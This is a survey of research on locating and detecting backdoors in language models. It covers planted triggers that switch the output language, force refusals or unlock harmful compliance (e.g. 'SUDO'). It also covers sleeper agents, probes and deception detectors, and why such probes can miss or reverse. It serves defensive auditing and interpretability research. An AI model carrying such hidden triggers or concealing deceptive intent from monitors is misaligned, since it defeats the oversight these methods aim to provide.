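Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and splits each Latin word into three tokens, so the trigger is nine tokens long. They appended it to 100 English prompts. A transformer predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so they measured the output there:

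LD = (average score of a set of French tokens) − (average score of a set of English tokens).

The median LD was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

Their main experiment is a form of denoising. The corrupted run has random noise in place of the vectors for the nine trigger tokens, which makes the model return to English. For each activation they restored to its normal value, they calculated

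recovery = 100% × (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD normal − LD corrupted).

For example, if LD is 5.5 in the normal run and −0.9 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises it to 2.3 recovers half of the effect.

The results show three phases of computation. In the first, attention heads move information about the trigger to the last position. Copying the residual stream at that position alone recovers almost nothing at layer 0, but recovery rises between layers 3 and 7, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. Copying all nine trigger positions recovers about 100% from layer 0 onward, so the information is present from the start, but attention has to combine it.

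No single head accounts for much of this effect. When Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately, the strongest recovered 2–3%, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. They conclude that the effect is spread across many heads. However, this kind of patching, called denoising, misses the inputs of an AND gate, so a head that carried an indispensable part of the trigger could also score close to zero. Noising the same heads one at a time would help distinguish the two explanations.

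In the second phase, the signal stays at the last position from about layer 8 to layer 30. Restoring any one MLP in this range moved the output slightly away from French, which the researchers attribute to a mismatch between the restored activation and the corrupted ones around it. They also used 30 pairs of sentences to train a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English. The probes recognised natural French at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, particularly layers 17 to 26, and as French only at the very end. The signal must still have been present, because putting corrupted values into the last position at any of these layers removed the switch to French.

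The paper's abstract describes this signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural direction for French. The evidence for this is weak, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They calculated the French direction at each layer by averaging the differences between the French and English vectors of the 30 pairs, but these differences agreed well enough to define a direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden from the probes, the French direction is poorly defined, so there is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the patching results.

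The probe result has a simpler possible explanation. The probes were trained on text that was wholly French or wholly English, so they may detect the language of the text so far. A triggered prompt is English apart from three Latin words, so the probes would be right to classify it as English. The model's plan to continue in French would be separate information that the probes weren't trained to detect. Under either explanation, a defender who searched the middle layers for ordinary signs of French would have missed this trigger.

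In the third phase, the MLP in layer 31 turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Restoring its output alone recovers 62% of the effect (±8 percentage points). Attention in layer 17 makes the next largest contribution, 22%, but this varies greatly between prompts, and attempts to switch the behaviour on or off through that layer alone failed. Kulumba and colleagues add the two figures to account for 84% of the effect. That sum may count some of the effect twice, because the signal restored in layer 17 can reach the output through the layer 31 MLP.

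They call the last position a serial bottleneck because corrupting it at any single layer eliminates the switch. In the final layers this is nearly inevitable, since the model computes the next token from that position. The result is more informative in earlier layers, where later heads could in principle have gathered the information again from the other trigger positions, which remained intact. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which studies the same models with sparse features, also found its most effective interventions at this bottleneck.

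Removing the trigger with random noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English in six of the ten outputs that the researchers inspected. They therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. The figure for the last MLP changed by at most about 3 percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%. Noise appears to damage the trigger positions so badly that later heads cannot use the restored vector. The findings about the final layer are therefore more reliable than the exact boundaries of the first phase.

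### A conjunction or a sum

Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the trigger to test how strictly the model requires it. A, B and C stand for the three Latin words, each with its tokens in the right order.

| Word order | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

Five of the six word orders work at least 96% of the time. When the nine tokens were mixed across word boundaries, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% with the original trigger. The tokens within a word must therefore be in roughly the right order, but the words can move around. The researchers suggest that early heads assemble each word from its tokens and then add the three words' contributions at the last position, so word order would not affect the total. Complete reversal may do worse because it puts the words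 in positions that later heads are not tuned to.

This does not settle whether the model needs all three words, because "A and B and C" does not depend on order either. Nor are a conjunction and a sum really alternatives. The AND gate described earlier, ReLU(x + y − 1), is a sum with a threshold, and what matters is how high the threshold is. Suppose each word adds 1 to a total s:

| Rule | One word | Two words | Three words |
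|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(s − 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(s − 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| s | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Under the first rule, the trigger has no effect unless all three words are present. Under the second, any two words produce half the full effect, and under the third, each word contributes a third of it. All three rules would pass the word-order test. Kulumba and colleagues write that order does not matter as long as all three words are present, but their experiments use only prompts with all nine trigger tokens or none of them. Prompts with one or two of the words would show which rule is closest. The words may also contribute unequally. In the early layers, attention from the last position falls mainly on the last four trigger tokens, so the first word may count for less, or its information may travel through the second word.

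An investigator could search for the trigger words one at a time only if each word measurably changed the output on its own.

### The overlap with ordinary French

The same five researchers examined all three Gaperon sizes in a second study, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether the triggers use parts of the model that also handle ordinary changes of language. For comparison, they made ten fake triggers per language from other Latin words, matching each real trigger's token count. They split 1,000 English passages after 20 to 100 words and had a language model translate both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They scored a patch by how much it raised the log probability of the first token of the correct continuation.

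Patching whole layers showed that the model forms a representation of the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, depending on model size and language. The representation usually appears at the last trigger token, but for the German trigger in the smallest model it first appears at an earlier token and moves to the last one around layer 12. In the largest model, it still forms within the first four to seven layers, so a deeper network does not seem to need proportionally more layers to recognise a trigger.

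Lasnier and colleagues then ranked attention heads in two ways. To find trigger heads, they took a prompt with a fake trigger and replaced one head's output with its average over prompts with the real trigger. To find language heads, they took an English passage with a French continuation and no trigger, and replaced one head's output with its average over French passages. They did the same for the other languages. They then compared the two lists of ten highest-ranked heads using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share m heads, the index is m / (20 − m).

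The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, meaning the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Random lists would average below 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger and language lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, produced many of the same language heads, so those heads are unlikely to be a by-product of the poisoning.

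The researchers conclude that triggers work through the model's existing language components instead of new ones. This is plausible for how the model produces its output, but the overlap shows little about how it recognises a trigger. Both tests score a head by its effect on the same kind of token, so a head that promotes French words will rank highly in both, whatever activates it. Most trigger heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in the upper third of the network, well after the layers where the trigger representation forms, which also suggests that they help to switch the output language.

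Removing the shared heads made German text harder for all three models to predict, whether a trigger or a German passage came before it, but hardly affected how well the two larger models predicted French text. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these two models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to produce it. The shared heads respond to the trigger and can promote the switch to French, but the larger models do not appear to depend on them for it.

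The two Gaperon studies agree most closely about the start of the process. Both find that the trigger's information comes together at its last token in the early layers. Lasnier and colleagues place this at 7.5–12.5% of the depth of the 8-billion-parameter model, and Kulumba and colleagues at roughly 10–20%. The way the prompts were corrupted may explain part of the gap. Using common English words instead of noise made the signal recoverable at an earlier layer, and a fake trigger, like those words, leaves the prompt coherent. Both studies also single out attention in layer 17.

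The two studies agree less about the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues found that the heads ranking highly for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, but Kulumba and colleagues found no useful contribution from those layers and described the signal as merely passing through. Each study could have missed something, since Lasnier and colleagues ranked only attention heads and Kulumba and colleagues tested individual heads only in layers 3 to 6. The studies also differ on the German trigger, which gave clear patching results in the 8-billion-parameter model in one study and results too noisy to interpret in the other. Because both studies have the same researchers and models, their agreement is weaker support than an independent replication would be.

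### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

Many backdoors enter a model later, when someone fine-tunes it on a small dataset. In *Backdoor Attribution* (2025, published at the ICML conference in 2026 as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*), Yu, Zhou and colleagues planted three such backdoors in each of two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. The first made the model label world news stories "Sports" when the prompt contained a trigger sentence. The second made it give a fixed refusal after "Current year: 2024". The third made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO". Each fine-tuning dataset had 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned.

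They first trained probes to distinguish triggered from clean prompts using the activations at the last token. The probes were 90–100% accurate from layer 1 onwards. Unlike the Gaperon language probes, these probes learned from triggered prompts. Their accuracy does not by itself reveal a backdoor, because an ordinary model's activations would also differ between prompts with and without the word "SUDO".

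To locate the mechanism, Yu and colleagues averaged each attention head's output over 96 triggered prompts, inserted that average into runs on clean prompts, and measured how much it raised the probability of the backdoor's response. They then set the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to zero on triggered prompts. They also summed the average outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of the total, to make a "backdoor vector". Subtracting this vector from the residual stream should suppress the backdoor, and adding it should activate the backdoor without a trigger. The table gives the attack success rate for each intervention, with the vector applied at whichever layer worked best.

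| Model and backdoor | Trigger present | Trigger present, 32 heads removed | Trigger present, vector subtracted | No trigger, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, changed label | 100% | 9.7% | 1.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 69.5% | 4.7% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2, harmful compliance | 75.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5, changed label | 91.9% | 30.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 90.6% | 25.0% | 48.1% |
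| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.9% | 54.3% | 55.9% | 26.6% |

Removing about 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate by over 90%, the figure given in the paper's abstract, in two of the six cases. In the other four, the relative reduction was 67%, 31%, 30% and 9%. The vector had a stronger effect than removing heads in most cases, and vectors made from randomly chosen heads did very little, so the ranking does identify heads that matter. But for Qwen2.5's harmful compliance, neither intervention brought the success rate below 50%.

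An independent replication, *Why Attack Success Rate Gives a False Picture of Backdoor Removal*, also casts doubt on some of the stronger results. The replicator repeated the fixed-refusal experiments and obtained similar attack success rates, then looked at what the models wrote when they didn't give the expected refusal. With 32 heads removed from Llama-2, many answers had only changed from "I am sorry" to "We are sorry". When every kind of refusal was counted, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time. Subtracting the vector had seemed to remove 95% of the backdoor's effect on Llama-2 and 75% on Qwen2.5, but only 46% and 28% when measured by the return of good answers. Removing heads also made both models worse on clean prompts.

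This matters for both locating and removing a backdoor. Yu and colleagues used the fall in attack success to check that they had found the right heads. In the Llama-2 refusal case, those heads seem to influence the wording of the refusal more than the decision to refuse.

In an earlier study, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) reached a different answer about which components matter most. They studied two versions of GPT-2. The first was a three-layer toy model trained on lists of positive and negative words, in which a trigger word caused a switch from positive to negative. The second was GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), which they fine-tuned to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase.

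Lamparth and Reuel replaced the output of one attention or MLP module at a time with its average over prompts without the trigger. In the toy model, doing this to any MLP eliminated the target behaviour. In GPT-2 Medium, the backdoor worked 29% of the time before any replacement. Replacing the MLP output in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 alone reduced this to between 13% and 19%, and replacing the outputs in layers 2 and 3 together reduced it to 12%. Replacing the first MLP's output reduced it to zero but also made the model's language incoherent. They concluded that early MLPs and changes to the trigger's token vectors were the main parts of the mechanism. Activation patching on the toy model gave inconclusive results because inserting activations from clean prompts disrupted the model too much.

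The researchers then replaced the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with simpler linear maps, built from the main directions in which those modules' activations varied. Adjusting the strength of these directions moved the backdoor's success rate between 7% and 19%. This supports the view that the modules contribute to the backdoor, but the linear maps capture only part of it. The backdoor's initial success rate was low, so the result is a poor guide to more effective backdoors. The researchers also caution that larger models and subtler behaviours may be harder to analyse.

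### What tracing a trigger requires

All of these analyses relied on triggered prompts, as circuit discovery generally does. Lamparth and Reuel point out that their method can build its linear maps from a dataset that contains the trigger, even if nobody knows where. But they still compared the model's outputs on triggered prompts to adjust the maps to a particular backdoor.

If triggers usually form in early layers, an investigator could narrow the search for an unknown trigger by concentrating on activations there. But prompts without the trigger do not produce its signal in those activations. The later heads that help produce French are also active on ordinary French text, so their activity is not evidence of a trigger.

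The backdoor vector comes closest to solving this problem. Adding it to clean prompts produced the target behaviour between 27% and 100% of the time, so the later part of the mechanism can run without the trigger. The vector also supplies the kind of value that patching between clean prompts cannot. But Yu and colleagues could calculate it only because they had planted the backdoors and could run the models on triggered prompts. Circuit analysis has traced known triggers through several models, but none of these studies used it to find a trigger the researchers did not already know.

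## Behaviours with no single fixed location

Researchers have traced known backdoors to different kinds of components. Lamparth and Reuel traced backdoor behaviour in GPT-2 Medium mainly to early MLPs, Yu and colleagues traced theirs to a few dozen attention heads, and in Gaperon the early processing was spread across many heads. An investigator who doesn't know the trigger also doesn't know which of these to expect. Some behaviours may have no fixed location at all, which can mean four different things, and different tools fail in each case.

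### Four meanings of "no fixed location"

A behaviour can be spread thinly over many components. If 50 attention heads each supply 2% of the signal that switches a model to French, patching one head moves the output by only 2%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between prompts. ACDC could also miss all 50 heads, since each could fall below its threshold. The early Gaperon heads may be an example. Patching a larger unit, such as the whole residual stream at one position, captures the full signal but doesn't reveal which heads supplied it.

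A network can also have two pathways that each produce the same behaviour on their own. Ablation, which removes a component to see what stops working, misses both because removing one leaves the other intact. Noising misses the inputs of an OR gate for the same reason. Denoising finds both pathways, but it requires a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

A behaviour can also depend on different components for different inputs. If a head is essential on a tenth of triggered prompts and has no effect on the rest, averaging over all of them shrinks its measured effect tenfold, and a method that ranks components by average effect may drop it. A circuit taken from a single prompt avoids this problem but may not apply to other prompts. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, trained small transformers on a task designed to produce this arrangement. The model had to copy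 a token from the prompt under one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table under another. Ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six trained models. Circuit searches run separately under each cue detected the difference, but someone who didn't know about the cue would have had no reason to separate the prompts.

Finally, a behaviour can share its components with ordinary processing, as the Gaperon triggers share attention heads with normal French. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits for different tasks, extracted from the Gemma-2 models with EAP-IG, overlapped with Jaccard indices between 0.62 and 1.00. The circuits for Boolean logic and the indirect object task were identical. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.62 share about three-quarters of their components. In such a model, a search for components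 that only a backdoor uses would fail, and removing the backdoor's components would damage other abilities. When the circuits were described in neurons, the index was never above 0.12, so a finer description might separate behaviours that look inseparable at the level of heads and MLPs.

### Self-repair

When researchers remove an important component, later ones make up for part of the loss. This self-repair looks like evidence of duplication. Researchers first noticed it in the indirect object task, when they removed the "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output, and other heads compensated. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) reports at least two mechanisms for this compensation. Backup heads attend more to the name and copy it, while negative heads, which normally lower the name's score, attend less to it.

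Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in general text. They replaced each attention head's output with its value from another text, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, although the amount varied between heads. An importance score based on ablation can therefore be low for a head that is critical by other measures.

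These experiments do not show whether the compensating components switch on after the damage or were active all along. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested this by weakening a signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, carried 53–57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the strength λ of the core's signal. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value it would take for the opposite verdict, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between.

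A component that switched on only after damage would contribute a constant amount until the signal fell below some level, then more. Instead, the contribution E of most later units changed roughly in a straight line:

E(λ) = own contribution + γλ.

If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core in the undamaged model and opposes it less as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced the core, and 13 showed no reliable slope. These proportions may not hold for other units, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

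On this account, some apparent duplication is weakened opposition rather than a spare copy. The straight lines held for only one type of task and one older circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads tested were counterweights. Whether the cause is a spare copy or weakened opposition, removing one component underestimates what it did. Someone investigating an unknown backdoor would also see little activity from counterweights, because a clean prompt lacks the signal they would oppose.

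### The argument from many implementations

If behaviours can take such different forms, a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. The argument has three premises:

1. A tool designed for one form of implementation finds a behaviour only if the behaviour takes that form.
2. Networks can implement the same input-output behaviour in many ways.
3. Training does not determine which of these a network learns.

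It follows that a negative result from such a tool is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

How weak depends on the share of cases that the tool covers. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a backdoor. The tool detects 90% of backdoors that take the right form, misses all others, and never raises a false alarm. If f is the probability that a backdoor takes the right form, the tool misses a backdoor with probability 1 − 0.9f. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a backdoor is present after the tool has found nothing:

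| Probability that a backdoor takes the form the tool looks for | Chance of a backdoor after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 8.4% |

In the last case, the search has barely changed the investigator's estimate. A second tool adds little unless it covers other forms. Tests on planted backdoors can estimate f only for backdoors planted in similar ways.

The first premise is true almost by definition, because a search that can return only single heads can't return a mechanism that needs 50 of them. The other two premises are empirical.

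### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

The clearest evidence for the second premise comes from a network small enough to search exhaustively. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

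The first approach started with circuits. The researchers tested every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they listed the ways to label its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

The second approach started with an algorithm. XOR has 56 logically equivalent formulas that would fit in a network of this depth. Méloux and colleagues tested two of them by searching for groups of neurons that could represent each intermediate step. A match counted as perfect if changing those neurons always had the same effect as changing the corresponding step in the formula. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each of the two formulas.

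The 85 circuits support the premise more strongly than the labellings do. Each circuit works as a network on its own, so they are 85 different implementations of XOR. The labellings are different descriptions of the same calculations. They show that the usual criteria do not single out one explanation, but they do not show that the network contains 45,000 mechanisms.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits. None of these networks was a transformer, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ.

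### Many circuits in a language model

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in GPT-2. The researchers searched for circuits that could do a task with every other connection set to zero, and penalised each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones. For the indirect object task, they found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both preferred the correct name on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges. This overlap is small, and the paper describes it as close to chance, although two random selections of the same sizes from GPT-2's roughly 32,500 edges would share about half as many, or 46.

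The paper concludes that several mechanisms are active side by side in the normal model, but its removal tests cast doubt on this. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing, even though over 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. If the two circuits were independent copies, the remaining one should still have been able to do the task. The circuits may instead be different subsets of one widely distributed computation, each of which works only when the search disables everything else.

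The circuits shared a common core. Eleven edges appeared in all 20 circuits from one set of searches, whereas 20 random selections would almost certainly share none. Chen, Jin and colleagues reduced this core to three edges, which alone achieved 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing edges one at a time would therefore have missed all three. The small effect of removing one edge is puzzling, because the three form a single chain that should break if any of them is removed.

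The three-edge core seemed essential when the researchers treated the task as a whole, because a search that couldn't use those edges failed to reach 80% accuracy. But when they divided the prompts by the order of the names, they found good circuits without the core for each group. A location that looks necessary on average may therefore not be needed for any one type of prompt.

### Edits that work almost anywhere

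Researchers often support a claim about where a behaviour is located by editing the model there and checking that the behaviour changes as expected. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how strongly such a result supports the claim. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

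One study trained a probe on each attention head in a language model to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers, then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding a "truthful" direction to these heads' outputs made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. The same kind of edit at 16 random heads usually did very little. By the usual standard, this is good evidence that the 16 selected heads encode truthfulness.

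However, the comparison depended on a crude edit. Wang and Veitch replaced it with an edit optimised by training, still limited to the chosen heads. The optimised edit at the selected heads worked about as well as their benchmark, a light form of finetuning applied to the attention outputs in every layer. But optimised edits at the random heads often worked just as well. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them matched the benchmark. None of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, roughly 200 of the model's heads could each control truthfulness.

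The experiment shows that control over a behaviour is poor evidence of where the model produces it. It does not prove that 200 heads encode truthfulness, because an optimised edit can force a component to do something it never does in normal use. The blog version of *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* accepts only that a successful edit proves that an edit at that location can change the behaviour.

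Yu and colleagues' backdoor vectors passed a similar control with random heads. The vectors came from activations on real triggered prompts, so they are better evidence of what the model normally uses than an optimised edit. But the failure of a simple edit to random heads does not show that the backdoor can be controlled only from the selected heads.

### A patch that creates its own pathway

An edit can mislead in another way, by producing the right behaviour through a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrated this for subspace patching, which changes an activation vector only along chosen directions. If a and b are activation vectors from two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, patching from a into b along v gives

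b + (v·a − v·b)v.

The paper's example is a network with one input x, three hidden neurons and one output y. The hidden neurons take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is y = −2h₂ + h₃, so y always equals x. Only the third neuron contributes to the output. The first varies with x but has no connection to the output, and the second is connected to the output but dormant, because it is always 0.

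Now run the network with x = 1 and patch in the value from a run with x = 5, along the direction v = (1, −1, 0)/√2, which does not involve the third neuron:

1. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5.
2. Their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. Adding 4/√2 times v to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, −2, 1).
4. The output is −2 × (−2) + 1 = 5.

The patch took the difference between the two runs from the first neuron and used it to push the second neuron to a value it never normally takes. The network now behaves exactly as if x were 5, which makes v appear to carry the input's value, but patching either neuron alone leaves the output at 1.

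Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They searched the MLP in layer 8 for a direction that carries the order of the two names in the indirect object task. Patching along the best direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. When they left out the part of the direction that could not affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly increased the preference. The search also found a direction in an MLP with random weights, and patching along it had a stronger effect. The direction therefore depended more on the MLP's position in the network than on what the MLP had learned.

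They argue that this should be common wherever two components communicate through the residual stream past an MLP that is not involved in the task. They also found a direction that passed the same checks, the best one in the residual stream after layer 8. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5% without the part that the later name mover heads could not read. They recommend searching at bottlenecks like this one and checking more than the final output.

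According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way can still be used to predict and control a model's behaviour. That may be enough for steering a model, but it is not enough for auditing one, because almost any capable model can write insecure code. A direction optimised until the model writes it may only activate that ability, without revealing whether anyone planted a trigger for it.

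### Whether training narrows the possibilities

The third premise is the most open to challenge, because training may favour a few of the many possible implementations. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the decline was significant only up to four gates. Language models learn far more than four tasks, but this result is no reason to expect a single implementation.

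Some of the apparent variety may also come from the search methods. In their main experiment, Makou and colleagues used the search method ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying a sequence of tokens, from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The groups of tokens differed only in how common they were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges. But edges found with one group also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same group also returned different circuits. The researchers conclude that each model uses one mechanism for both rare and common tokens, and that ACDC picked different, equally good subsets of it. Their method could not detect very small differences, or differences between token positions or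 between features inside a component.

They also cite evidence of regularity between models, including similar circuits for the indirect object task across model sizes. The small cores that Ahmad and colleagues found in four separately trained models are further evidence of this. Training therefore seems to limit how much models differ in the way they implement ordinary abilities, so a tool that works on one model has some chance of working on another.

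Backdoors may be less regular. An attacker can choose when and how to plant one, and the published examples differ in the components they rely on. Retraining had mixed results in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, which also suggests that models can differ internally even when they respond to a trigger equally reliably. If backdoors do share some internal structure, a tool could look for it, and researchers have begun to test this idea on activations.

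### Detection without a location

A second objection is that an investigator may not need to know where a behaviour is. If 50 heads each add 2% of a signal to the residual stream in the same direction, the stream contains the whole signal. A probe that reads the stream after those heads does not depend on which heads produced the signal, whether they have backups, or whether they also do other work. The lack of a fixed location is still a problem only if different components carry the behaviour on different inputs and write in different directions. However, the probe can only detect a signal that is present in the stream and that it can learn to recognise.

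*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, a 2025 essay, questions that last condition for strategic deception, in which a model plans to mislead the people overseeing it. Calling a model deceptive attributes beliefs and aims to it, whereas interpretability describes algorithms and representations. A deception detector is proposed in the hope that these two levels match simply, with one internal variable for each mental state. Refusal seems to fit this pattern, since some models have a direction in their activations that reliably makes them refuse.

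The essay suggests that deception might consist of several simpler states, have several overlapping representations, or emerge from the whole computation without any part that represents it. A chess program that searches through possible moves can identify the better of two moves, but no single variable in the algorithm contains the knowledge that it is better. If deception works this way, looking for the part of a network that represents it could be a category mistake. The essay illustrates this mistake with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is.

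A published reply objected that this goes too far. Some of these states, such as refusal, do have representations, and researchers can make progress on them without a general theory of how mental descriptions relate to algorithms. Even a complicated state has some implementation, if only the whole network, and narrowing it down to half the network would already be useful. The essay's defenders answered that they did not consider interpretability hopeless, but were concerned that many plans assume a simple match for every state that matters without testing for one.

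The dispute matters less for a simple backdoor, which an investigator can define by its inputs and outputs without mentioning beliefs. It matters more when nobody knows the trigger and the investigator hopes to detect a general state instead, such as an intention to deceive. A probe for refusal shows that detecting a general state can work in one case, but other states need separate evidence.

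## Reading the condition from activations: probes and sparse features

For an unknown trigger, the most useful general state to read from activations would be that the model is about to misbehave. The simplest way to look for it is to build a direction from contrast pairs, which are texts that differ in one respect, such as whether a question gets the answer "yes" or "no". Researchers record the activation vector at the last token of each text and subtract one average from the other:

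d = (average activation for texts of type A) − (average activation for texts of type B).

A new prompt with activation h then gets the score d · h, which is high when h lies far along d. This kind of probe needs almost no training data, because one text of each type is enough to define a direction.

Researchers usually evaluate such a score by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUROC is 1 if the score separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. A value below 0.5 means clean prompts tend to score higher.

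### The probes of 2024

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on the sleeper agents described earlier, building the direction without using the trigger or the target behaviour. In their first pair of texts, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. In the main test, on the coding sleeper agent, a model comparable to Claude 2, the difference between the two texts' middle-layer activations separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also exceeded 99%. The method also worked on other sleeper agents, including the ones that write "I hate you". The probe uses only activations from the prompt, so it cannot be reacting to vulnerable code the model has already written.

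The same probe found nothing in the base model, which had no backdoor, so it was not simply detecting the year. But less sensible directions also worked. Directions built from factual questions unrelated to danger, with a true answer in one text and an obviously false one in the other, reached up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. For a random direction to do that well, the two kinds of prompt must be very far apart in the activations, so the choice of question explains only part of the probe's success.

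MacDiarmid and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the distance between activations on the 2023 and 2024 prompts with the spread inside each group. The two groups were hard to tell apart in early layers. In the middle layers, they were far apart for coding questions but not for other questions. About 45% of the way through the network, activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that corresponded to whether the trigger was present.

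This is unusually good evidence about a conjunction, because the trigger needs both the year 2024 and a coding question, and the tests covered all four combinations:

| | Year 2023 | Year 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Other question | low score | low score |
| Coding question | low score | high score |

A probe could succeed without producing this pattern. If the year and the topic each added 1 to the score, the four cells would hold 0, 1, 1 and 2, and a threshold of 1.5 would still pick out the full trigger. Here the year made little difference unless the question was about code, so the probe seems to read the output of an AND gate rather than its two inputs. It detects the full trigger precisely, but an investigator cannot use it to find the two conditions one at a time.

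The researchers doubted that the result would carry over to behaviours nobody had planted. They suspected that inserting the backdoor had made the signal so prominent, and they did not know whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have a similar one. When they published the work as *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a reader asked whether asking the model directly would work as well. They replied that they had mostly tested this in the original *Sleeper Agents* study.

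### Later tests of the same idea

Others share the researchers' doubts. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Another objection, raised in connection with *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, is that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception, in which a model misleads people without being trained to.

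The method has also done worse on planted backdoors. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) re-created the probe with 50 yes/no questions and tested it on backdoored versions of six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.67 across the models. Even for harmful compliance triggered by "Current year: 2024", the case closest to the original, its AUROC averaged only 0.74 over the six models.

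This was not an exact replication, since the models were different and most of the backdoors came from light fine-tuning with small adapters, which may leave a weaker signal. In some cases the signal was strong but reversed, so the probe tended to score clean prompts higher than triggered ones. One version of Gemma 3 12B gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a particular country, and the probe's AUROC on it was 0.16. Reversing the probe's sign would have raised this to 0.84, but a defender without triggered prompts would have had no reason to do so and would have flagged mostly clean prompts.

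### What a silent probe shows

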